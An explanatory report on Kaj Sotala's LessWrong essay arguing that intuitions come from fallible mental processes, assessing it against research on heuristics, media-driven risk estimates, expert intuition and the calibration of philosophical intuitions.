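# "Your Intuitions Are Not Magic": Kaj Sotala's argument that intuitions come from fallible mental processes

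## What does the post argue?

"Your intuitions are not magic" is a short essay about why people trust judgments they cannot explain, and what goes wrong when they trust those judgments too much. Kaj Sotala posted it on 10 June 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Sotala used to do research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He now works as an emotion coach and writes a newsletter. An old version of LessWrong's About page listed the essay first among three readings for newcomers.

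In this report, an intuition is a judgment that seems true to a person who cannot observe the steps that produced it. LessWrong's topic page *Intuition* defines it slightly differently, as the ability to acquire knowledge without conscious reasoning. That definition excludes false judgments, because knowledge must be true, but Sotala is writing about judgments that may be false. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that answers a hard question with little effort and is right often enough to be useful, such as guessing a wine's quality from its price. A bias is an error in a predictable direction rather than a random one. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is biased, and its owner can subtract two once she knows about the error.

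### Tests that fail without warning

Sotala starts with statistics. People who know how to run a statistical test but not why it works often misuse it badly. Every test rests on assumptions about the data. When those assumptions are false, the test usually still produces a result with no obvious sign of error, but the result does not mean what the user thinks it means.

His main example is Pearson's correlation coefficient, the usual measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from 1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 (no linear trend) to −1 (a perfect falling line). To calculate it, one takes each observation, notes how far each of the two quantities lies from its own average, multiplies the two distances, and adds up the products. Dividing by a measure of the spread then keeps the answer between −1 and 1. Sotala gives no figures, but a small invented case makes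 his point. Suppose five patients take different doses of a medicine:

| Dose | Benefit | Dose minus its average (2) | Benefit minus its average (2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The products add up to zero, so the correlation is exactly zero. Yet the dose completely determines the benefit, which is always the dose times (4 − dose). A researcher who reads the zero as "the dose makes no difference" will discard a medicine that works well at a dose of 2. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wanted to know whether dose matters, and the correlation only measures whether benefit rises or falls with dose along a straight line.

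The correlation for the first three rows alone is about 0.96, and a straight line is a decent guide to them. One commenter defended linear methods on this ground, arguing that they are often good enough within a limited range and that problems start when people extend the line beyond it. That is a fair defense, but it doesn't refute Sotala's point, because the user has to plot the data to find out where the range ends. Sotala refers readers to Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have almost identical averages and correlations but look very different on a graph.

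### The vitamin example

As an example from real research, Sotala links to a post by another LessWrong user, PhilGoetz, criticizing a large review of vitamin trials. The review, *Mortality in Randomized Trials of Antioxidant Supplements for Primary and Secondary Prevention* (Bjelakovic, Nikolova and colleagues, 2007), pooled 68 trials with 232,606 participants and concluded that beta-carotene, vitamin A and vitamin E may increase mortality. PhilGoetz objected that the analysis assumed a linear relationship between dose and effect, although vitamins help in small amounts and harm in large ones. Many of the trials used large doses. The average dose of vitamin A was about 20,000 international units a day and the highest was 200,000, while PhilGoetz put the toxicity threshold at 15,000.

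The invented medicine illustrates the error. If two more patients take doses of 5 and 6, the same rule gives them benefits of −5 and −12. The best-fitting straight line through all seven points now falls by two units of benefit for every unit of dose. Anyone who followed that line would take no medicine, although a dose of 2 is still best.

Commenters disputed his reading of the study. One picked out nine of the better-run trials with moderate doses and found that in six of them, people taking supplements died at a higher rate. That doesn't suggest a hidden benefit, though the nine estimates were too scattered to show much either way. Another asked who had established that the doses were toxic. A further objection was that almost any study could have included a curved term, so a reader who may dismiss this one for lacking it may dismiss nearly all of them, and that a critic should get the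 data and redo the analysis.

The paper supports PhilGoetz only in part. Its main result comes from comparing deaths among people given supplements with deaths among people given a placebo or nothing. In the 47 trials with a low risk of bias, the death rate was 5% higher in the supplement groups. Bjelakovic and colleagues considered dose only in a separate regression across trials. When they tested each factor alone, the doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A were associated with higher mortality, but the dose of vitamin E was not. When they included all the factors together, none of the three doses had a significant association. PhilGoetz was therefore wrong that the main result came from fitting a line through doses, though his complaint does apply to the regression. It also remains true that a comparison lumping small doses with enormous ones is weak evidence about an ordinary multivitamin.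 A later LessWrong post, *understanding the evidence for killer supplements*, tried to reconstruct the method. Its author first thought the review had ignored dose altogether, then noticed that it had not and added a correction saying that PhilGoetz's criticism probably still applied.

Three members of the original team later split the trials by dose. Bjelakovic, Nikolova and Gluud (2013), in *Meta-Regression Analyses, Meta-Analyses, and Trial Sequential Analyses of the Effects of Supplementation*, found 6% higher mortality with beta-carotene above 9.6 milligrams a day. At or below that dose, they estimated 10% lower mortality, with an uncertainty range from 31% lower to 17% higher. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. They thought the relation between vitamins and mortality might be U-shaped, the kind of curve PhilGoetz had in mind, but the data on small doses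 were too sparse to settle it.

This barely weakens Sotala's argument, because the correlation example is enough to support it. PhilGoetz had also admitted that he could not work out which test the researchers had run, so the episode is a decent illustration of the dangers of opaque methods, though not quite in the way Sotala intended.

### From the test to the brain

The second step of the argument applies this point to the mind. People constantly estimate what causes what, which plans will work, and how common things are. They draw on a mass of stored information that they never consciously review, and their estimates depend on assumptions, as a formal test does. In Sotala's example, people judge how common various causes of death are as if newspapers reported a fair sample of them, without ever deciding to assume this.

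Third, Sotala argues that people see the answers their intuitions give but not how those answers are produced. Someone who wonders how frequent a kind of disaster is gets an answer from her "unconscious processes", as he calls them, which are a black box to her. If she knew how they worked, he writes, she could tell when their results were reliable, when they needed correcting and when they were plainly wrong.

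The comparison with statistics is good, but a person relying on intuition is worse off than a careless user of statistics. Statisticians have written down what Pearson's coefficient assumes, and the user can learn those assumptions in an afternoon. Nobody has written down what a hunch assumes, and there is usually no data to plot either, because the experiences behind the hunch have blurred together.

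A person who can't see how her intuitions work is also in a better position than Sotala suggests, because she can check how often they have been right. One commenter described someone who once worked through a proof and now remembers only the conclusion. She can't see the steps either, but she is still right to rely on the result. The commenter thought her confidence should depend on how often her hunches in that area have held up when she checked them. This doesn't refute Sotala, who does not claim that hidden workings make a judgment false, but he writes as though a person must understand how an intuition works to know when to trust it.

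### Why people hold on to their intuitions

In the fourth and boldest step, Sotala argues that people sometimes keep an intuition that science or mathematics contradicts outright, because the science seems absurd and the intuition seems firm. He finds it ironic that they hold on to their intuitions "exactly because we do not know how they work". A doubter can attack each part of a scientific argument, but can't do the same to a feeling of certainty, because it has no parts that anyone can lay out and examine.

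This contains two claims. The first, that the feeling can't be broken down and examined, follows fairly directly from the third step. The second, that people cling to intuitions for this reason, is a claim about psychological causes, and Sotala offers no evidence for it. One commenter called it unproven and unlikely. Another proposed a different explanation, that people don't understand the process and also have a lifetime of experience in which it has been right far more often than wrong. They also remember the successes better than the failures. Even a teenager has ten or fifteen years of instinctive behavior that mostly worked.

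The two explanations can be applied to an exchange elsewhere in the comments about the Monty Hall problem. In this problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door among the other two and offers a switch. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which is two times in three, but most people feel that the odds are even. One commenter recalled finding each step of this argument reasonable but still rejecting the conclusion, even after dealing out trial rounds with a pack of cards. The commenter accepted it only after learning that the right people believed it. Another was convinced by drawing the tree of possible outcomes with roommates.

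These are anecdotes, but past success alone doesn't easily explain the stubborn case, because nobody has a lifetime of winning at this game. The confidence must come from other kinds of judgment that did work, and a person can carry it over without noticing only because she cannot see that she now faces a different sort of question. Hidden workings alone don't explain the confidence either, since a stranger's tip about a horse is just as opaque and most people trust it less for that. It seems likeliest that past success supplies the confidence and opacity stops people from withdrawing it where it doesn't belong. This is close to what the second commenter said, and it would make Sotala's "exactly" too strong.

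Explaining how an intuition arises should weaken people's trust in it if they trust it only because they can't see how it works. If its past success also matters, they may need to see it fail repeatedly on the same kind of question. The commenter with the pack of cards was trying to arrange such failures, but an interruption ended the trials too early.

### What Sotala concludes, and what he leaves out

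In the fifth step of his argument, Sotala advises people to study the cognitive sciences, learn how their intuitions work and how to correct for the mistakes, and make a habit of questioning their own minds. An intuition won't answer every question correctly, just as even a reliable hammer won't mend a broken window. Misapplying a test of a new drug can kill people, and trusting an unexamined hunch can ruin a career or a relationship.

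Learning about how intuitions go wrong does not let people observe the mental processes that produce them. A reader who learns that news coverage distorts estimates of danger still cannot watch her own estimate forming. But she now knows that her estimates tend to be too high for dangers that newspapers cover heavily, and she can lower them, just as someone whose scale reads two kilograms too high can subtract two kilograms. This helps with biases, but not with errors that have no consistent direction.

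The essay is milder about intuition than its title suggests. Sotala grants that intuitive estimates are often accurate. For example, people's guesses about the relative numbers of restaurants in different fast-food chains come close to the truth. He also grants that when intuition and science conflict, the science is sometimes flawed, and people are then right to stay with their intuition. He gives no rule for telling when this is the case. He does not describe intuitions as algorithms; a commenter made that connection through an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. He also says little about whether people can train their intuitions to be better, beyond general advice to study and to question.

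Much later, a reader asked whether the essay assumes that rationality is nothing but statistical and logical inference, so that any departure counts as a fallacy. Sotala replied that he could hardly remember what he had been thinking, but that he had at least meant that a significant part of forming accurate beliefs is basically the same as statistical inference. He was unsure whether he would once have called it the only part, but he would not endorse that claim now, and he thought the essay worked without it. He seems to be right, because the argument only requires that a question have an answer that does not depend on how sure anyone feels, such as how often a disaster happens or what effect a dose has. The argument applies less well to judgments about what is worth wanting, because it is harder to say what a correct answer would be.

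## Does the psychology behind the post hold up?

Sotala's argument requires that intuitive judgments come from mental procedures that rest on assumptions, and that those assumptions are sometimes false. Psychologists have good evidence for both claims. But the evidence for his main example, that newspapers distort people's sense of how common different causes of death are, is much weaker than it looked in 2010.

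### Judging by what comes to mind

The newspaper example depends on the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described someone who estimates a town's divorce rate by thinking of divorces among her acquaintances. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

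People can sense how easy it would be to recall examples without actually recalling any. In one study, people had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guesses correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually named. This fits Sotala's picture of a black box, since a person can reach an estimate without looking at what it is based on.

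In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, like "ask".

Later work casts doubt on this explanation. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, noted that 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in first place. Someone who knew only this would get the five chosen letters wrong without using availability. They then tested German speakers on a wider range of letters, comparing first place with second. Words with the letter in first place generally came to mind more easily, so people who judged by ease should have favored first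 place throughout. Instead, the participants' answers mostly followed the true proportions, although they overestimated low ones and underestimated high ones. The study differs from the 1973 one in language and letter position, but it shows that people don't always judge frequency by ease of recall.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked how many different committees of a given size ten people can form, a problem that avoids the difficulty of choosing fair letters. Choosing two members is the same as choosing eight to leave out, so there are as many committees of eight as of two (10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45). Yet people's estimates fell as the committees got larger. Small committees are easier to picture, because ten people split into five separate pairs, while any two committees of eight share at least six members.

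Sotala also granted that people are good at judging the relative numbers of restaurants in fast-food chains. His link for this is dead, and a commenter could only suggest a 1992 article it might have led to. But the general point is sound. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite many studies in which people's frequency estimates were close to the truth, at least in how they ranked the items.

### The bat and the ball

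In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick described a broader process called attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of the one asked, without noticing. For example, someone who wonders how common divorce is may instead judge how easily she can think of divorced people.

The standard illustration is a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone who is new to the puzzle first thinks of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so

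*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. Ten cents would be correct if the bat cost $1, rather than $1 more than the ball. As with the correlation of zero in the medicine example, the arithmetic is correct, but for a different question.

Kahneman and Frederick explained this with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow kind that depends on working memory (the small store of information a person holds in mind while using it). Fast thinking produces the answer of 10 cents, which slow thinking may or may not correct.

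Later experiments complicated this picture. In seven studies reported in *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) had people answer the puzzle quickly while doing another task, then let them think again. Those who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time. Some researchers still doubt that most correct answers arise this way, but it seems clear that some people get the puzzle right by intuition.

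Sotala himself had revised his view by then. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (Sotala, 2019) argued that slow thinking consists largely of fast, automatic steps that working memory strings together. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might see at once that 10 × 24 is 240, hold that number in mind, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408.

In this account, neither fast nor slow thinking is inherently biased. Someone can learn a bad rule and apply it slowly and carefully. Slow thinking can correct a faulty intuition only if the person knows a better procedure and recognizes when to use it, and that recognition is itself fast and automatic. For example, people asked how popular the president will be in six months tend to answer with how popular he is now. Knowing about this mistake does not help someone who fails to notice that she is facing that kind of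 question. In the 2010 essay, Sotala urged readers always to question the workings of their minds. This account adds an important qualification, which is that they have to rely on some intuitions to know when to question the others.

### Is it a blegg?

A commenter connected Sotala's essay with an older one, Yudkowsky's *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008). Yudkowsky argued that an intuition is what a cognitive algorithm looks like to the person whose brain is running it. A cognitive algorithm is a procedure the brain carries out, described by its inputs, steps and outputs.

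His example is an imaginary factory where a worker sorts two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain the metal vanadium. "Rubes" are red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. In *Neural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky had described two simple neural networks, each a set of connected units that switch each other on or off. Both could predict an object's unseen features from the observed ones.

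Network 1 has one unit for each of the five features and a connection between every pair of units, ten in all. If the worker sees something blue and furry, those two units push the others toward "egg-shaped", "glows" and "vanadium". Signals pass back and forth until the network settles, which may take a long time. The same evidence can also count twice, as when activity in the "glows" unit strengthens the "vanadium" unit, which in turn strengthens the "glows" unit.

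Network 2 has a sixth unit in the middle, which stands for "blegg". Each feature connects only to this unit, so five connections are enough. The observed features switch on the middle unit, and it predicts the rest in a single step. The difference in connections grows quickly as features are added. With 100 features, Network 1 would need 4,950 connections and Network 2 only 100.

Suppose that an object is blue, egg-shaped, furry and glowing but contains palladium, and the worker has checked all five features. These observations fix every unit in Network 1, but the middle unit in Network 2 can still be on or off. A mind built like Network 2 would therefore feel that it still had to settle whether the object was really a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks that disputes over whether Pluto is a planet, or whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, persist for the same reason. The people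 arguing may agree on every observable fact and still feel that something is unsettled.

This is a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky says neither network is biologically realistic. He only guesses that the brain is closer to Network 2. A later commenter who knew more neuroscience thought the brain was probably closer to a version of Network 1 with fewer connections, but still considered the lesson correct. Another commenter pointed out that features which go together often have a common cause. If one geological process makes bleggs and another makes rubes, "is it really a blegg?" can mean "which process made it?", and that has an answer. So feeling that a question is still open doesn't prove that the question is empty. The example does show how that feeling could come from the way a mind stores information, even when there is nothing left to find out.

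Yudkowsky also explains why people cling to their intuitions slightly differently from Sotala. He thinks they don't recognize them as intuitions at all. Someone who looks at a green cup thinks the cup is green, not that her brain has constructed a picture of a green cup. The Monty Hall commenter under Sotala's essay fits this well. That person was sure switching doors would not win more often "in the real world". To the commenter, the fifty-fifty answer seemed to be a fact about the doors, so the proof had to contain a trick.

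### Newspapers and causes of death

Sotala writes that people overestimate the frequency of causes of death that the media over-report, because their brains treat disasters in the news as events they witnessed. This idea goes back to *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which studied how people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. The claim was already familiar on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had used the same research in *Availability* (2007).

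In one of their experiments, 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper estimated how many Americans die of each cause every year. The researchers gave each person one true figure as a guide. They told 40 people that motor-vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the results from the motor-vehicle group:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate compared with the usual estimate for a cause that common |
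|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 times |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 times |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 times |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 times |

The last column matters because people overestimated rare causes in general and underestimated common ones. Their average estimate for diabetes was too low by a factor of 18, but they would have underestimated a typical cause of that frequency by a factor of about six, so only the remaining factor of three is peculiar to diabetes. Their estimate for tornado deaths was too high by a factor of nearly eight, but a factor of less than two is peculiar to tornadoes. The newspaper theory has to explain these smaller, leftover errors.

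Newspaper coverage seemed to explain people's errors fairly well. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was the more common of the two. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes. Of the eight characteristics that Lichtenstein and colleagues measured, the number of deaths in the newspaper had the strongest correlation with the leftover errors. Lightning doesn't fit, since it is a dramatic way to die but people underestimated it relative to other rare causes. The researchers also suggested that young people's own experience may mislead them even if they never read a newspaper, because they know few victims of strokes or diabetes.

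Lichtenstein and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help, which bears on Sotala's advice to learn about one's errors and correct them. They told 30 students that people overestimate deaths that are easy to imagine, easy to remember or well publicized, and asked them to avoid this. Those students did no better than 22 who got no warning. The researchers also showed people 19 badly wrong answers from earlier students and asked them to improve each one. When people were given an explanation of the likely causes of error, 54% of their new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% when they weren't.

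Unlike the owner of the faulty bathroom scale, the students knew at most which way they were likely to be wrong, not by how much. Diabetes killed 95 times as many people as syphilis. Earlier students had estimated the ratio at 2.4, and those who got the warning estimated it at 9.7, which was closer but still far too low.

### Friends rather than headlines

Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the most overestimated causes were sensational, but they never tested this statistically. Pachur tested it in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024) and also searched for replications. He found two that measured both people's estimates and media coverage, both of which he had co-written. One had 45 participants in Germany and the other had 85 in Switzerland.

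Pachur used the 1978 team's descriptions to divide the causes into dramatic and undramatic ones. He then compared each cause's true rank with its rank in people's estimates. In the motor-vehicle group, for example, diabetes was more common than 32 of the other 40 causes, but people's estimates placed it above only 25. Its score would be 25/40 − 32/40, or about −0.18. Tornadoes should have ranked above 9 causes but ranked above 13, which gives +0.10. Comparing ranks removes the effect of the general tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, because that tendency doesn't change the order, but it can also miss errors too small to change the order.

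He gave the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and a value below 1 favors the other hypothesis. Here the alternative is that there is no difference between dramatic and undramatic deaths:

| Hypothesis | US, 1978 | Germany | Switzerland | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The media over-report dramatic deaths | 747 | 1.9 | 15,941 | 2,430 |
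| People overestimate dramatic deaths | 8.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.137 |

The German figure of 1.9 for the media is inconclusive, but it rises to 62 when ratings of how dramatic each death seems replace the two categories. So the media over-report dramatic deaths in all three countries, while people's judgments are biased toward dramatic deaths only in the original American data. Taken together, the judgments fit the hypothesis of no bias about seven times better than the hypothesis of a bias.

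Pachur also found that the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew was a strong predictor of their estimates, with a Bayes factor of about 120. For media coverage the Bayes factor was 0.17, which is moderate evidence against any link. Coverage predicted the estimates in the 1978 data but not in the other two data sets.

When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates from studies that had not measured media coverage, the Bayes factor for a lean toward dramatic deaths rose from 0.137 to 0.40, which is inconclusive, so a small lean may exist. The link with acquaintances is only a correlation and doesn't prove that people make their estimates by thinking of people they know.

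Still, Sotala's explanation looks wrong. If the brain treated news stories as personal experience, people's estimates should lean clearly toward the deaths the news over-reports. Pachur suggests that people discount examples they know only from the media. That would make their intuition more sophisticated than Sotala thought, and more accurate too, because deaths among acquaintances matched the true order of causes more closely than media coverage did.

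This is compatible with the availability heuristic, since acquaintances are also examples that come to mind, as when people in Tversky and Kahneman's example estimate the divorce rate by recalling divorces among people they know. It is also compatible with Sotala's more general point that people's estimates depend on a sample they never inspect. A student's friends are a poor guide to how many people die of strokes, and she may not realize she is relying on them.

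The advice to correct for known biases holds up less well. A reader who applied the newspaper example would lower her estimate for every kind of death that gets heavy coverage. If she is like the people in the German and Swiss studies, she would be correcting a mistake she wasn't making, and her estimates could become less accurate.

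## When can an intuition be trusted, and can it be trained?

Sotala wrote that people who knew how their intuitions worked could tell when to rely on them, but he didn't say what they should look for. The best-known test comes from Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an intuition can be trusted if the situation offers cues that reliably predict what will happen and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

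### A test that two opponents accepted

Daniel Kahneman learned early to distrust intuition. In the 1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but his feeling of certainty did not weaken.

Gary Klein began by studying fire commanders. He expected them to choose by comparing two plans, but they usually thought of only one. A commander recognized the kind of fire he faced, pictured his plan in action, and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it didn't, he changed it or turned to the next plan that came to mind.

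Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer, much as a small child recognizes a dog without being able to say how. On this view, skilled intuition requires something to recognize and a chance to learn it. Klein's firefighters had both, while many of the professionals whose failures interested Kahneman lacked one or the other.

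Nurses who care for newborns also meet both conditions. Some of the nurses Klein's colleagues studied could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers took them through particular cases and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital ward is a high-validity environment, meaning that what a nurse can observe is reliably linked to what happens next. She also soon finds out whether she was right.

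A stock trader is in a much worse position. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, other traders would already have acted on it and moved the price, so there is little for the trader to learn to recognize, however long he practices. Some traders will still do well by luck. If 1,000 of them guess at random each year whether the market will do better or worse than usual, with an even chance of being right, about 31 (1,000 ÷ 2⁵) will be right five years in a row. A short record can therefore look excellent by chance, which is a problem for the commenter under Sotala's essay who would trust hunches according to their track record. It also matters whether there were reliable patterns to learn.

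The trader can't detect the problem by noticing how sure he feels. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. People who hear that a student read fluently at age four tend to guess that her college grades are equally impressive. The guess feels right because it fits what they heard, but early reading is a weak predictor of college grades.

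Real experts can make the same mistake just outside their specialty. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at spotting fraud, and a financial analyst who can tell that a company will prosper may not know whether its shares are overpriced. Weather forecasters and engineers seem better at recognizing their limits, perhaps because they quickly find out when they are wrong.

When cues are weak, a simple formula often works better than human judgment. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules were often wrong too, but they used weak evidence the same way every time, while people often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice.

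One weakness of the test is that it can be hard to know whether an environment has reliable cues. In a study lasting some fifteen years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein inferred that political events are unpredictable that far ahead. That is plausible, but the experts would also have failed if useful cues existed and nobody had found them.

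### Tasks that suit experts

Klein and Kahneman were not the first to explain the disagreement in this way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers who admired experts had mainly studied fields like physics, while those who doubted them had mainly studied fields like clinical psychology. He thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied. His list of task features, which a LessWrong writer later applied to forecasts about AI, runs roughly as follows:

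| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they are judging stays the same | it keeps changing |
| the decision is about things | the decision is about behavior |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
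| they get feedback | they get none |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| they can break the problem into parts | they can't |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well in the studies Shanteau reviewed. Stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some parts of their work and badly at others.

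Many of these features occur together, so the list doesn't show which matter most. Some can also be changed. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that early steelmaking had many of the features in the right-hand column, and that metalworkers moved it toward the left-hand column as they learned to measure and repeat what they did. Someone facing a hard task can sometimes do the same by breaking it into parts or arranging to get feedback.

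### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also make intuition worse. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is prompt and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. One of his examples, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

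Choosing people for a team can create a milder version of this problem. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* points out that selected athletes get coaching and funding, while rejected athletes lose the chance to show what they could have done. If a coach picks 20 of 100 young runners on a hunch and 15 of them succeed, she'll probably conclude that she has a good eye. But if three-quarters of any group would have succeeded with her coaching, her hunch added nothing. To find out, she would have to coach some runners she expected to fail.

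Hogarth thinks people can train their intuitions, and that schools neglect this because they concentrate on teaching analysis. His main advice is to choose settings with good feedback and to pay attention to what that feedback measures. One easy way to get better feedback is to write down a guess, and how sure one is of it, before learning the answer. After enough guesses, a person can see whether the things she called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. A written record shows this match between confidence and results, called calibration, better than memory does.

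People can also teach each other the cues. Researchers worked out what the experienced nurses were noticing, confirmed the findings at another hospital, and wrote a training program for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the program spread widely, though they don't say how much it improved the detection of infections. The example is still a good answer to Sotala's worry about black boxes, because outsiders learned a good deal about how the nurses' intuitions worked by asking about real cases, even though the nurses couldn't see this themselves.

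### When snap judgment wins

Even a fairly accurate intuition may be worse than careful thought. Hogarth suggests comparing the likely bias of the intuition with the chance of making a mistake in the analysis. If an optical illusion makes one line look longer than another, analysis is clearly better, because a ruler gives the answer. When a problem has many parts and nobody knows the right formula, an intuition from a kind environment may be safer. When someone makes a complicated investment in a field she doesn't know, both methods are bad, and Hogarth doesn't predict which will do better. He had not tested the scheme as a whole.

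The two methods also fail in different ways. Hogarth imagines a shopper who expects to pay about $100 for groceries and hears that the bill is $2,376.53. The cash register can be exact to the cent, but the clerk has misplaced a decimal point. The shopper's rough estimate is good enough to catch the error.

In one experiment Sotala describes, people predicted how well others would like certain advertisements and estimated facts such as the length of the Amazon. Asking them for reasons made their predictions worse and their estimates better. Expertise also matters. *In decision-making, it might be worth trusting your gut* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reported two studies, one of which involved telling real designer handbags from fakes. Experts did about as well by intuition as by analysis, but they beat novices only when both groups used intuition.

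Luke Muehlhauser applied this research to philosophy in a series of LessWrong posts in 2011. He traced intuitions to three sources: evolution, unconscious learning, and attribute substitution (answering an easier question without noticing). He then listed comparisons of quick and careful judgment. Basketball experts predicted the results of a tournament better when they answered spontaneously, and intuition also worked better for recognizing some faces, voices and routes. Deliberation worked better for estimating quantities, judging some kinds of probability and drawing conclusions from "if" statements. Muehlhauser thought the evidence for intuition was strongest when people choose products to take home, but he noted that none of the tasks where it might excel closely resembled philosophy.

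Later research has cast doubt on some of this evidence. Scientific American's *Can We Rely on Our Intuition?* cites a well-known 2006 paper by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in support of intuition, and Muehlhauser relied on the same paper. In one of its experiments, people read descriptions of four cars and then either thought about them for four minutes or solved word puzzles. When the descriptions were long, those distracted by the puzzles chose the best car more often. In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to repeat this kind of result with 399 people, under the conditions most likely to produce it, and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from small studies and could easily have been flukes.

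The finding that describing a face can make it harder to recognize was replicated more successfully. In the original experiment, people watched a film of a bank robbery and later tried to pick out the robber, and those who had described his face did worse. In 2014, a group of more than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment and found that describing the robber shortly before the lineup lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. There is no good evidence, however, that people make better complicated choices by thinking about something else.

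### The calibration dilemma

Philosophers often use intuitions as evidence. In one standard case, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Many philosophers feel that Bob only believes, and doesn't know, that Jill drives an American car, and they reject theories of knowledge that imply he knows it.

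In 1998, the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that nobody can test such intuitions in a useful way. Irikefe explains the argument in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* with Cummins's example of Galileo's telescope. When critics suspected that the mountains on the moon were a defect of the instrument, the proper response was to point it at something whose size and shape were already known. Cummins called this calibrating the telescope, which is different from calibration in the sense of matching confidence to results. To do the same for intuitions about knowledge, a philosopher would need another way to find out who knows what, such as a finished theory of knowledge. But then she could consult the theory and ignore her intuitions, so Cummins concluded that calibration is possible "only when it is not needed".

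Outside philosophy, this dilemma is easy to escape. The blood test gives nurses an independent check on their intuitions, but a baby with an infection can't wait for the result. An intuition can be worth having because it is faster or cheaper than the check. The dilemma is serious only where no check ever becomes available. This seems to be true of Bob's case, because no later event will show whether he knew.

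The natural reply is that we can test intuitions on cases with known answers and, if they do well, trust them on similar cases where we don't know the answer. Galileo had to do the same with his telescope, since, as Irikefe notes, he could test it on towers but not on lunar mountains. Eye tests also fail to meet Cummins's standard, because the optician relies on her own eyes, which someone else must have tested. If the standard rules out ordinary eyesight, it is too strict.

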